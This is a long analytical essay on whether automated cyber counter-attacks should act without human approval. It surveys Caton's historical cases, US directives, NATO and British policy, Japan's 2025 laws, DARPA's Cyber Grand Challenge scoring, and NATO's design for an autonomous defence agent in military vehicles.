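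Jeffrey Caton, an American defence consultant, considered a more drastic kind of counter-attack in *Exploring the Prudent Limits of Automated Cyber Attack*. If a state suffered a cyber attack of strategic importance, its software would strike back in kind, both to deal with that attack and to prevent others. Caton assumed that this would soon be technically possible and asked what should restrain it.

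He looked for an answer in three incidents from recent history. The most instructive is Norway's launch of a research rocket in January 1995. Norway had launched more than 600 such rockets since 1962 and had told the Russian embassy about this one twice. But the rocket was almost twice the size of any before it, its flight resembled the start of a nuclear attack, and the notice had not reached the right people in Moscow. President Yeltsin and General Kolesnikov activated their nuclear briefcases. They waited almost seven minutes, until it was clear that the rocket was not heading towards Russia.

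In 1983 Soviet leaders wondered whether Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real nuclear strike. They relied on Operation RYAN, an intelligence programme that looked for predetermined signs of an attack and whose design encouraged alarming reports. An automatic system that worked from fixed indicators could have the same fault. Caton's third case was from 2007, when China destroyed one of its own satellites and misjudged both the debris and the international reaction.

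From these cases and the literature on cyber conflict he drew several limits:

- Establish that an attack has really happened. The *Tallinn Manual* offers eight criteria for judging how serious an incident is, but even scholars may disagree about applying them. Software with fixed indicators would act as though the disagreement did not exist.
- Consider resilience before retaliation. If a country's networks can keep working after an attack, its leaders have time to think.
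- Introduce automatic responses gradually and tell potentially hostile states about them. Caton suggested a cyber version of the strategist Herman Kahn's 44-step ladder of nuclear escalation, on which a state might publicly mark where its automated responses are switched on.
- Agree with allies on who designs and maintains the system. A response may also damage computers in countries outside the dispute, which might have automatic responses of their own.
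- Consider the harm to cyberspace as a whole. Here Caton borrowed from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who would permit cyber war only against those who endanger the common information environment.

Resilience buys time, and it can also remove much of the reason for delegating a strike. Under the rule for acting without approval, if delay and a mistaken strike would each cost a billion euros, a strike is worthwhile at 50 per cent certainty. If good backups reduce the cost of delay to 100 million, the required certainty rises to about 91 per cent.

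Caton's history is less helpful for cyber defence than it first appears. Seven minutes were enough in 1995 because the Russians could track the rocket's course. Seven minutes into a network attack, a defender may know only that more computers have failed, and the evidence about who is responsible may still be misleading weeks later. Caton also chose his cases to illustrate bad judgement, and one of them, the Chinese satellite test, was not a response to a suspected attack. He thought luck had probably done more than careful thinking to prevent a disaster during Able Archer, which is a reason to be wary of machines that copy human habits but gives little support for relying on human judgement.

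Announcing the threshold for an automated response also carries risks. An attacker who knows the threshold could stay just below it, or could deliberately trigger the response while posing as a neutral country, as in Boothby's example.

### Operations too fast to supervise

In *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations*, a second paper at the conference, Caton (2013) considered what happens when people have less than a second to intervene. He proposed a threshold of about 650 milliseconds, the time a chess grandmaster takes to see the danger in an opponent's move. Below that threshold, people can design a system and study the results afterwards, but the idea of a human on the loop means little.

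Caton's main worry was that automated systems that work properly alone might behave badly together. His example was 6 May 2010, when the main American share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes. He attributed the fall to well-designed trading programs reacting to one another. Programs and people made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as 100,000 dollars. The authorities cancelled most of these trades after the market closed.

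Caton connected the crash with the work of Didier Sornette, who studies extreme events in complicated systems. Sornette uses "dragon-kings" to mean extreme events that are unlike the smaller disturbances around them and can arise when many similar parts are tightly linked. A small push may be enough to start one. Caton thought armed forces were building such systems by giving everyone the same software, centralising their networks and automating their responses.

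Caton drew on a theory of industrial accidents associated with Charles Perrow to suggest that central control might not help. Under this theory, somebody at the centre needs to be in control when one failure leads quickly to the next, but when the parts interact in complicated ways, the people closest to each part need freedom to deal with surprises. An automated cyber command would have both features, so it could not easily satisfy both needs.

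Caton sketched four possible futures, which differed in who uses automated defences and whether military operations run over the internet. In the one he labelled "Self Inflicted", only the armed forces use automated defences, and they do so on separate military networks. He thought this future likely to produce dragon-kings, even though it sounds the safest, because the systems would be so alike and so closely linked.

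Caton's comparison with the stock market needs more support than he gave it. Trading programs react to the same prices, which every sale changes. Defence systems on two separate networks share no such signal unless one of them does something that affects the other. Caton assumed that the links between systems would be strong enough for the comparison to hold, but he did not measure them. His fear is most plausible where thousands of machines follow the same rule on a single network, or where automatic counter-attacks cross borders. Damage from cross-border counter-attacks would also be harder to undo, because no authority can cancel attacks between two hostile states the way a day's trades can be cancelled.

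Prescott and Hiller disagree with Boothby and Caton less than it appears. Prescott and Hiller focus on the damage that occurs while people deliberate, and think designers can do much of the judging in advance. Boothby and Caton focus on the evidence available when the response begins, and doubt that anyone can judge it in advance when an opponent is falsifying it. A defender can know a great deal about the machines on its own network and the effects of disconnecting them, so Prescott and Hiller's argument is stronger there. Boothby and Caton have the better argument about strikes on other people's computers, because a defender knows far less about a relay abroad, where the opponent controls much of what the defender sees.

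### Active defence and "righteous malware"

The Tallinn centre continued the discussion in June 2014 with a conference on active cyber defence. The term had no settled definition. In the foreword to NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2014), Jakobson and Ottis quoted DOD's 2011 definition, which describes a real-time ability to find, analyse and mitigate threats, if possible before they affect DOD's networks. They themselves took the term to cover a wide range of actions, including deceiving an attacker, rearranging one's own network and taking offensive measures.

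In the first paper of the same proceedings, Robert Dewar of the University of Glasgow defined active defence more strictly, as detecting and mitigating breaches in real time, combined with aggressive countermeasures outside the victim's network. He distinguished it from fortified defence, which relies on strong perimeters, and resilient defence, which keeps services running. He thought the three approaches complemented one another. An officer with permission to conduct "active defence" in DOD's sense could do much of it without leaving the home network, while in Dewar's sense the same permission would include a response outside it.

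One way to make such a response automatic is to release a program that finds and disables the attacker. Cobb and Lee (2014), who both worked for the antivirus company ESET, set out to discourage this in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*. They used the term "righteous malware" for software that interferes with a computer without permission, on behalf of a state or cause whose supporters consider the interference justified.

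Cobb and Lee began with an old dispute about whether a computer virus could ever be beneficial. In 1994 the researcher Vesselin Bontchev had asked specialists why they thought it could not, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Cobb and Lee applied these to an automated counter-attack, in which a government's virus analyses an incoming attack, identifies the computers it comes from and tries to disable them. They saw problems under all twelve objections.

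Several of the problems are practical. Nobody can foresee every computer that the virus will pass through, and the target may change its software just before the virus arrives. Even commercial software companies, which test their products extensively, keep engineers ready to fix problems after release. Antivirus programs might also detect and block the government's virus. The government cannot count on staying anonymous either, since the people who carried out the operation know who did it, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed how hard it is to keep such secrets.

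The target can also learn from the code used against it. Cobb and Lee compared malicious code to rocks, arrows and throwing spears, which are still usable when they land, so the enemy can send them back. Criminals had already adopted techniques seen in Stuxnet, including using stolen certificates to make malicious software look legitimate.

To show how hard malware is to control, Cobb and Lee quoted Raymond and his colleagues, who admitted that even careful controls may not prevent a weapon from hitting the wrong target. Raymond's group had concluded that commanders must weigh this risk against the value of the target, as they would with other weapons. Cobb and Lee wanted something closer to certainty. In their checklist, they ask anyone considering righteous malware whether they can guarantee that it will finish its work before anyone detects it, that no adversary or criminal will copy any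 of its techniques, and that it will not harm public trust.

No weapon could pass that test, and very little ordinary software could. The checklist also omits the harm the alternatives would cause, even though Cobb and Lee accepted that malicious code can be less deadly than bombs. As they conceded, some of Bontchev's objections apply mainly to programs that copy themselves. A shutdown command like the one in the Coreflood case avoids many of these objections because it goes only to computers that already report to a seized server.

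Their evidence about trust is indirect too. In their survey of American internet users, about one in five said they did less banking online because of what they had learned about government surveillance, and half said they were less likely to trust technology companies. These people were reacting to news of spying, and might feel differently about a counter-attack on a hostile state. An antivirus company also has its own reasons for wanting governments not to make or use malware.

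The objection about reuse is the hardest to answer because it applies even when the counter-attack hits the right machine and works perfectly. The simple rule for acting without approval counts the cost of an error, *C*, only when the alarm is false. If every strike also reveals a technique whose loss costs *R*, acting is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than (*C* + *R*) / (*C* + *D*). If *C* and *D* are a billion euros each and *R* is 200 million, the required certainty rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If *R* is larger than *D*, striking is not worthwhile even when the defender is certain.

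## Rules that left cyber effects to human authority, 2012 to 2025

In the autumn of 2012 the US government adopted two policies that bear on automated counter-attacks. In October President Obama signed a secret directive that dealt mostly with which officials had to approve cyber operations abroad. In November the Pentagon published its first policy on weapons that choose their own targets, but it did not cover cyber operations.

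### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its exceptions include mines, unguided munitions and "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations".

The directive excluded autonomous cyber weapons largely for bureaucratic reasons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, wrote in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the group did not leave them out because it thought they were unimportant. Its members expected any policy on autonomy to be hard to get through the Pentagon, and thought that adding cyber would involve so many more offices that they might end up with no policy at all. The exclusion is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought cyber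 weapons needed less supervision than missiles.

Because of the exclusion, a cyber weapon escapes several duties that apply to a drone or a missile battery:

- Its developers need not show, in realistic tests, that it works against an opponent who adapts.
- It need not finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions. (The 2023 version added a limit on the area, which would be awkward for an attack that crosses four countries on its way to a server.)
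- Its operators have no right under the directive to a display they can understand and a clear procedure for switching it off.
- Three senior officials need not approve it before development and again before it enters service.

Even if the directive had covered cyberspace, much of cyber defence might not have needed senior review. The 2012 text waives that review for supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against very fast or numerous attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. It also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. Software that isolates infected machines on a base resembles a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and disabling a hostile server is arguably closer to jamming than to bombing. Excluding cyberspace therefore probably matters more for testing and operator controls than for senior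 review.

The directive would not have put a human in the loop either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broader involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. This is close to pre-authorisation. A commander who understood a network well could satisfy the requirement by approving a set of automated responses in advance.

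Other rules still apply to cyber weapons, including the law of war, the rules of engagement and the American cyber doctrine's separate order for action abroad. DOD's ethical principles for AI, which the defence secretary adopted in 2020, also cover the whole department. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but this one-sentence principle is much easier to satisfy than a test programme. The principles also apply only to AI, so a simple rule that automatically attacks whatever address an attack seems to come from could fall outside both the principles and the directive.

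Even for ordinary weapons, the directive binds only the Defense Department and not, for example, the CIA, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch points out in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

### The exclusion since 2012

DOD made only administrative changes to the directive in 2017 and issued a new version in January 2023. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core was unchanged. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". This wording is shorter than the old wording and, if anything, a little broader, since it no longer mentions operations. The 2023 version also requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change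 substantially. That rule could be a heavy burden if it covered cyberspace, because attackers constantly change their methods and a defending agent would have to change with them.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires a review every year after that. No reliable public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

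The memorandum does not mention the cyber exclusion, but its general policy covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt, with no exception for cyberspace. These systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. That describes a human on the loop, or perhaps only a human who corrects problems after the system has acted.

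Official descriptions of the existing policy don't always match its text. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". No version of the directive requires this, and the Congressional Research Service's reading contradicts the official's claim. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), by contrast, says that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently" removed the human judgment requirement. The directive was still in force five months later, when the White House ordered its revision, which casts doubt on that reading of the memo.

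The exclusion may become harder to defend as the definition of a weapon changes. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, it would have to explain why the directive requires testing for software that picks a building for a missile but not for software that picks a hospital's server for deletion.

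### Who approves an American operation abroad

Obama's October 2012 order, Presidential Policy Directive 20, dealt directly with approval. In June 2013, *The Guardian* published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor.

The order separated defence of the government's own networks from operations meant to produce effects outside them. Operations abroad were judged mainly by their likely consequences. The president personally had to approve any that were reasonably likely to cause "significant consequences", which included loss of life, serious damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or the economy, and significant retaliation against the United States.

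The order also had an emergency clause for when there was no time to ask the president. The defence secretary or another agency head could then act against an imminent threat or an attack in progress, under procedures the president had approved. The official first had to determine that the action was necessary in self-defence to prevent deaths or lasting national damage, and that defending the network or calling in the police would not be enough. The action had to be non-lethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to have significant consequences.

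A program could check some of these conditions, such as how long its own action lasts, but predicting whether a foreign government would retaliate would be much harder. The clause therefore gave little support to an automatic strike, unless an official had made the determination beforehand for a narrow class of cases. It is not publicly known whether the president's procedures allowed that.

The military came to see the process as too slow, because many departments could object to an operation before a decision was made. In August 2018 President Trump replaced the order with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, whose text is still secret. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace.

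That month Congress also passed the defence authorisation act for 2019, which allowed the president and the defence secretary to have Cyber Command act in foreign networks against an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The action had to be appropriate and proportionate.

*The Washington Post* reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company in St Petersburg, on the day of the American midterm elections the previous November. Election dates are known years ahead, so the planners of this early operation could choose the target, study it and obtain approval long before it began.

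The 2018 changes moved authority from the president to the secretary of defense, so fewer people had to approve an operation. As far as outsiders can tell, the changes gave no authority to software. Someone who has read the memorandum might know otherwise, but this is one of the points about automated response that public evidence doesn't settle.

### MonsterMind

The best-known allegation that the United States was building an automatic counter-attack dates from August 2014. James Bamford, a journalist who has written several books about the NSA, interviewed Snowden in Moscow for *WIRED*. Snowden described a program called MonsterMind, then under development. He said it would scan internet traffic entering the United States for patterns typical of foreign attacks and block any attack it found. It could then strike back at the source with no person involved.

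Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where they are. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the American program might retaliate against a Russian hospital. He also objected on privacy grounds, because the program would have to analyse practically all private traffic entering the United States from abroad.

There is little evidence for MonsterMind. Bamford had Snowden's account but published no document describing the program, and the NSA declined to comment. It is unclear whether the agency ever finished it. Kim Zetter noted in a companion article for *WIRED* that Snowden had not specified what striking back would involve. It might have meant disabling the attacking computer, or only the malicious program running on it. Disabling the whole computer could do much more harm if it belonged to a hospital, for example.

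The objection about innocent machines holds whatever the truth about MonsterMind, and better detection does not answer it. If an attacker routes traffic through a hospital's server, a perfect detector would correctly identify that server as sending the attack, and the hospital would still lose it. The simple rule for acting without approval leaves out this harm to bystanders, which occurs even when the alarm is correct.

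Supporters of automation can fairly reply that this argument applies only to the second half of MonsterMind, the strike. If the program only blocked the hospital's traffic at the border, the server would keep working and its owner could ask for the block to end. The two halves would also have been treated very differently under the 2012 order, because a strike that shut down a foreign hospital could easily have had significant consequences and so would have needed the president's approval.

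### How a NATO commander obtains a cyber effect

NATO faced a problem the United States did not, because its commanders do not own the weapons they use. When the allies recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations in 2016, commanders had to plan for it as they did for the air and the sea. A commander can ask members for aircraft and take operational control of them for a campaign, but governments were unwilling to lend cyber tools in that way. A cyber tool often works only while the target is unaware of the weakness it exploits, and telling thirty-odd allies about it raises the risk that the target will find out.

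The allies' compromise was a system of sovereign cyber effects under what they called strong political oversight. They worked it out from 2017 and endorsed it at their Brussels summit in 2018. By the end of that year, the United States, Britain, Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands had offered to contribute. NATO wrote the system into joint doctrine in 2020 with AJP-3.20, which it is now reviewing.

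The alliance has not published the full procedure, but its doctrine and public statements are enough to reconstruct the main steps:

1. The North Atlantic Council, where the members decide by consensus, approves the operation and its rules of engagement.
2. The commander's planners decide what they need. They might want an air-defence headquarters to lose contact with its radars between two and four in the morning. They ask for that result and leave the method open.
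3. Targeting staff and lawyers check the request against the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the kinds of target the Council has allowed.
4. The Cyberspace Operations Centre, at NATO's military headquarters near Mons, takes the request to members that may be able to help.
5. A member's government decides whether to accept. It applies its own law and its own approval rules, and it can refuse.
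6. If it accepts, its own cyber unit carries out the operation under national command, and coordinates the timing with NATO. It need not reveal the tool.
7. The member reports the result, and the commander's staff judge whether it was good enough to send the aircraft.

Even if the Council had already acted and each of the next five steps took only six minutes, which is unrealistically fast for a government, the request would still take half an hour. By then, the average criminal intruder tracked by CrowdStrike would have moved to a second machine.

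HQ SACT, NATO's transformation command, has asked for AI tools that generate and compare courses of action and support targeting, and for ways to stop allied cyber operations from interfering with one another. Such tools could shorten the second and third steps and some of the coordination. They could not supply a member's consent or get a national unit into a computer it has never entered, which can take months.

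A member could in principle agree in advance to deliver a particular effect when stated conditions arise. The fifth step would then be a quick check, which the member's own software might perform. But the government would be promising to attack on the basis of NATO's alarm, perhaps against a target it had not examined that day. It would also have to tell the alliance what it could do, which the arrangement was designed to avoid.

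The delay in approving sovereign cyber effects is tolerable for most of NATO's purposes. Approval for an attack on a radar link at two in the morning can begin days before. The approval chain is too slow only for stopping an intrusion already under way. In that case, NATO can block and isolate on its own networks without asking anyone, and a member under attack can respond under its own law without waiting for a NATO request. AJP-3.20 assigns these decisions to commanders, staffs and governments, and it has no separate rule for software that responds by itself.

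### Principles for AI, with cyberspace left unmentioned

NATO instead addressed autonomy through its AI strategy. The October 2021 version set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept them. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, quotes the core of the responsibility principle as "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply".

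As in the American directive, "appropriate" allows a person to approve each action in one system and to set the limits beforehand in another. The wording does not forbid an automated response, provided that somebody is answerable for it. The governability principle adds that people must be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that misbehaves. That ability is useful for software that isolates machines at a headquarters, but after a mistaken strike abroad it can only prevent further strikes.

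NATO's autonomy plan of 2022 applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. According to the published summary, NATO wants members to be able to combine their systems and manage "different levels of autonomy", and it has its Data and AI Review Board help put the principles into practice. For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO adds the guiding principles that states endorsed at the United Nations in 2019. The summary neither mentions nor excludes cyberspace, so the plan presumably covers an AI agent defending a NATO network, but the summary does not specify which actions such an agent may take.

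The alliance has a doctrine that explains who may authorise a cyber effect and a set of principles for autonomous machines, but neither gives much guidance on how to combine them. An officer would have to use both to work out whether a defensive agent may act on a rented server in a commercial data centre.

### Britain regulates the technology, Japan the intrusion

Britain's defence ministry has gone further than NATO in turning principles into procedure. Joint Service Publication 936, whose current edition dates from November 2024, sets rules for dependable AI across British defence. The Cove reports that its standard is "appropriate human oversight", within a wider policy of meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess each project's ethical risks. Projects with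 greater risks need approval from more senior people.

JSP 936 has no exclusion like the American one, so a cyber agent that uses AI comes under the same process as a drone. That process mostly concerns whether a system is fit to use, and does not list which cyber responses may happen without approval. The ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, accepts that real-time supervision can sometimes be an inappropriate constraint, and gives the example of a warship that has to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than its crew could react. A British officer could use that reasoning to support automatic blocking. It applies less easily to a strike on a relay, because an incoming missile is plainly hostile, while a relay may belong to an uninvolved party such as a hospital.

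Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and before 2025 the country's police and armed forces had no clear legal basis for entering and disabling an attacker's server in peacetime. On 16 May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence, with full operation planned for 2027.

The laws allow the government to collect certain internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders or passes through the country, to find the machines behind an attack. Software must first filter the traffic automatically and keep only technical data, such as network addresses and commands, so that officials do not read people's messages. This requirement partly addresses Snowden's complaint about MonsterMind.

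Japan leaves the task of disabling a server to people. Specially designated police officers can enter and neutralise a server if leaving it alone would risk serious harm. If an especially sophisticated and organised attack from abroad targets important systems, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to act alongside the police. A new independent five-member commission must normally give its approval before either acts. If the server is in another country, the officers must also consult the foreign minister.

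JSP 936 covers an AI program that isolates laptops at a British air base, but Japan's commission would not be concerned with a similar program at a Japanese base. A Japanese officer who disables a foreign server by typing every command by hand normally needs the commission's approval. JSP 936 would not apply to a British officer who did this, because no AI is involved. The authority would have to come from the separate rules under which ministers oversee British cyber operations.

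Japan's arrangement is the clearer of the two about responses outside one's own networks, and it requires approval from a commission that does not run the operation. Its weak point is that officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards when there is no time to obtain approval. Attacks that justify entering a foreign server will often be urgent, so the commission could end up reviewing many operations only after they have happened. Even in urgent cases, the law gives the power to designated officers and has no provision for software to use it alone. An officer who wanted an agent to disable servers overnight would have to argue that switching it on beforehand was the decision the law requires.

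## The first autonomous defenders, 2016 to 2019

In 2013 Guarino knew of no truly autonomous agent outside classified work. Three years later DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a one-day contest in Las Vegas in which seven machines broke into one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. The following month a NATO research group began designing an agent that would run inside a military vehicle and fight intruders there, often with no way to request human approval.

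### Seven machines in Las Vegas

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge on 4 August 2016, with a first prize of two million dollars (DARPA, 2016). More than 100 teams had started, each building a "cyber reasoning system", a computer meant to do the work of a team of security specialists. People could tune the system beforehand but could not touch it during play. Human help also meant disqualification in the previous year's qualifying round, according to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015).

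All seven finalists began with the same programs, each of which provided a service over a network. The organisers had written the programs for the contest and hidden flaws in them, so no system could look up a known repair. Each system had to find the flaws, replace its own copies of the programs with repaired ones, and send its rivals inputs that exploited flaws they had not yet repaired. Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, shows 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or less than six minutes a round.

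Mayhem, the entry from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, looked for flaws using fuzzing and symbolic execution (Defense One, 2016). Fuzzing means throwing random or invalid data at a program and watching for a crash. It finds shallow faults quickly, but if a program fails only when four particular bytes of a message have one exact value, random data would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution handles such cases by treating the message as an unknown, as in algebra. The software follows the program's instructions, notes the condition at each fork, and solves for a message that reaches the code being tested. But the number of possible routes doubles with each independent fork, so 30 forks give about a billion routes. Mayhem's two components therefore shared promising inputs through a database, so that the fuzzer could start from a message that symbolic execution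 had worked out and explore quickly from there.

A system that found a flaw in a program could both exploit it and patch it. Dutcher, Grosen and colleagues (2018) built Mechanical Phish, which analysed code, generated attacks to prove that the flaws it found were real, and then patched the software. A system could also protect a program without first finding its flaws. Xandra, from a team called TECHx, added checks before certain jumps in the code so that a hijacked program would stop instead of running the attacker's instructions, though each check took time to run.

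### What a patch cost

The scoring formula, which fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced together from DARPA's documents, charged for that time. For each service in each round, a system scored

availability × security × evaluation × 100

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the service lost features or used too many resources. The security score was 2 if no rival broke in and dropped towards 1 if rivals did. The evaluation score rewarded attack, ranging from 1 for no successful exploit to 2 for an exploit that worked on every rival.

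We can leave attack aside and ask when a patch was worth installing. Let *a* be the availability of the service after a patch that fully works, and let *q* be the chance that a rival will exploit the flaw if it stays. The patched service scores 200*a*. The original scores 200 if no rival exploits it and 100 if one does, which averages 200 − 100*q*. Patching pays when

*a* > 1 − *q*/2

If the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, a patch is worthwhile only if the service keeps more than 90 per cent of its availability. Even if an attack is certain, a patch that halves availability brings no benefit.

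According to Computerworld, Rubeus, built by a team from the defence company Raytheon, installed a patch that used so much processing power that its other services slowed down. It later removed the patch, apparently because of the slowdown, and stayed vulnerable. Mechanical Phish must also have lost points because of slow or broken services. In round 2 it scored 850 points for 14 services, but it would still have scored 1,400 if all 14 had run normally and rivals had broken into every one.

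fuzyll also calculated what a system would have scored if it had connected and then done nothing at all.

| System | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *A system that did nothing (estimate)* | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

A team that did nothing would have finished third and won 750,000 dollars. This estimate is probably generous, since some attacks may have failed only because every rival had patched its system, and those attacks would have worked on an unpatched one.

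Mayhem, the winner, did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. From round 71 to round 94, its score was exactly that of the imaginary idle system. It gained about 11,450 points of its final 11,540-point lead over that system in rounds 7 to 26. Among the seven systems, Mayhem ranked first for keeping its services running but sixth for both defence and attack.

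Doing nothing scored well because the attackers were weak. In the second half of the contest they never broke into more than four services in a round, usually out of 15. The final also deducted no points for flaws that no rival found, whereas the qualifying round had counted flaws the organisers knew about. An officer who has seen a bad update take down a headquarters may find the result sensible, but it does not show that defenders should leave systems alone, because a real intruder may find those flaws later.

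The contest also removed most of what makes military cyber defence hard. The programs ran on a testbed that existed only for the event, so a rival's server could not belong to a bystander such as a hospital. Each system had permission to replace any of its own programs and to attack any of its six rivals, so nobody had to work out who was behind an attack. A system that crashed its own service lost only points.

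Mayhem competed against people once, when DEF CON, the hackers' conference held alongside DARPA's contest, invited it to play in the conference's own competition. The organisers had to adopt the format of DARPA's contest so that Mayhem could take part. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, predicted that Mayhem would finish last. It did, although it was ahead of some human teams at times.

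David Brumley, who led the winning team, argued for such machines on the grounds that experts could not examine every new piece of software. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, noted that a new app appeared in the Google and Apple stores every 13 seconds. This is a good argument for automatically inspecting software before it is used, when a mistake does little harm, but it is less relevant to defending a computer that an enemy has already entered.

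### A vehicle out of contact

The NATO group, IST-152, started from that computer. Its chairman was Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Guarino was one of its contributors. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the group's design, and is a major revision of a first version from 2018. A reference architecture is a common plan of a system's parts, and the group hoped that countries using the same plan would build agents that could work together. Kott, Théron and colleagues contrast the agent with the machines in DARPA's contest. The agent's job is to find and defeat malicious software that has already got in, and it leaves repairing flaws to others.

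They reasonably start with a single vehicle, ship or drone that has at least one computer an enemy has, or may have, entered. They cite a 2018 American government audit that found weaknesses that could stop a mission in nearly all major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017.

The group's main assumption is that nobody outside the vehicle can help. In an ordinary organisation, sensors send their data to a central office, where analysts decide what to do. In battle, the enemy may jam the radio, or the crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid being found. Drones have no crew, and the crews of other vehicles are unlikely to have the skill or time to hunt for malicious software.

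In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) argue that human decisions are too slow for systems that must almost never fail. They propose that security centres with human staff defend office systems, while autonomous agents defend weapons and communications systems. The centres would also defend command systems in peacetime, but agents would take over in combat.

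Kott's own argument, in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), relies more on numbers. He expects the battlefields of 2035–2050 to be full of robotic vehicles, munitions and sensors, with perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometre in a large city. He argues that an enemy could hack any of the army's machines, so none would survive for long without a cyber agent to protect it. He also admits that the AI of the time could not act intelligently in such a place.

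Isolation is a stronger argument for autonomy than speed. A quicker approval procedure, or the extra teams of advisers that Prescott considered, could help a commander who is short of time, but neither helps if no message can get through. However, the isolation argument applies to fewer computers, because most military computers are at headquarters with a working cable.

It also fails to distinguish a cyber expert's help from the crew's. A tank commander may know nothing about malicious software but knows whether the tank needs its radio for the next five minutes. The agent could ask the crew about that even when no expert is within reach. The group's requirements provide for both a local and a remote human controller, but in its worked examples the agent mostly sends its questions by radio.

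If the agent asks for permission while the link works and acts alone when it fails, an enemy who can jam the link can control when people are consulted. The group does not discuss this further difficulty.

### From a changed file to a plan

The group illustrates the agent with the example of an infected vehicle. During maintenance, malware passes from the mechanics' equipment into the vehicle management system, which controls how the vehicle drives. On the battlefield, it spreads first to the battle management system, which shows the crew their orders and the positions of friendly and enemy forces, and then to the radios.

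**Sensing** comes first. The agent collects system logs, network traffic and the results of file checks, and it monitors its own memory for tampering. It has to clean all this input because an enemy may feed it bad data. It detects nothing during the infection, but later detects a connection between the vehicle management and battle management systems.

The agent then **judges the state of the system** by comparing what it has sensed with a model of normal behaviour. Kott and his co-authors expect this to be feasible because most army systems, unlike office laptops, have precisely defined operating limits. The agent marks both systems as suspect. Its confidence rises when a check finds that something has altered the battle management system. It detects the attempt to enter the radios but not its success. It rates the vehicle management system as compromised with the highest probability only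 when the vehicle starts responding oddly. In this example, the agent gets no information at two of the six steps, including the loss of the radios.

**Planning** uses two functions. One, *f*ₐ, takes the current state and returns the possible actions. The other, *f*_w, takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow. Applying them in turn produces a tree of possible futures. If each state allows ten actions and each action has three possible results, a four-step plan has 810,000 possible endings, so the agent must discard most branches early.

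In the group's example for this stage, the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed, and the agent detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. The agent can take no action, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. It predicts that shutting down the radio may make a weapon malfunction.

**Action selection** compares these futures with the agent's goals, which may include protecting the crew, keeping data intact and completing the mission. The group gives no figures, so the scores below (out of 100) are invented and assume a 60 per cent chance that an intruder is really transmitting.

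| Option | If there is an intruder | If the alarm is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| Shut down the radio | 60 | 50 | 56 |
| Shut down all computers | 30 | 25 | 28 |

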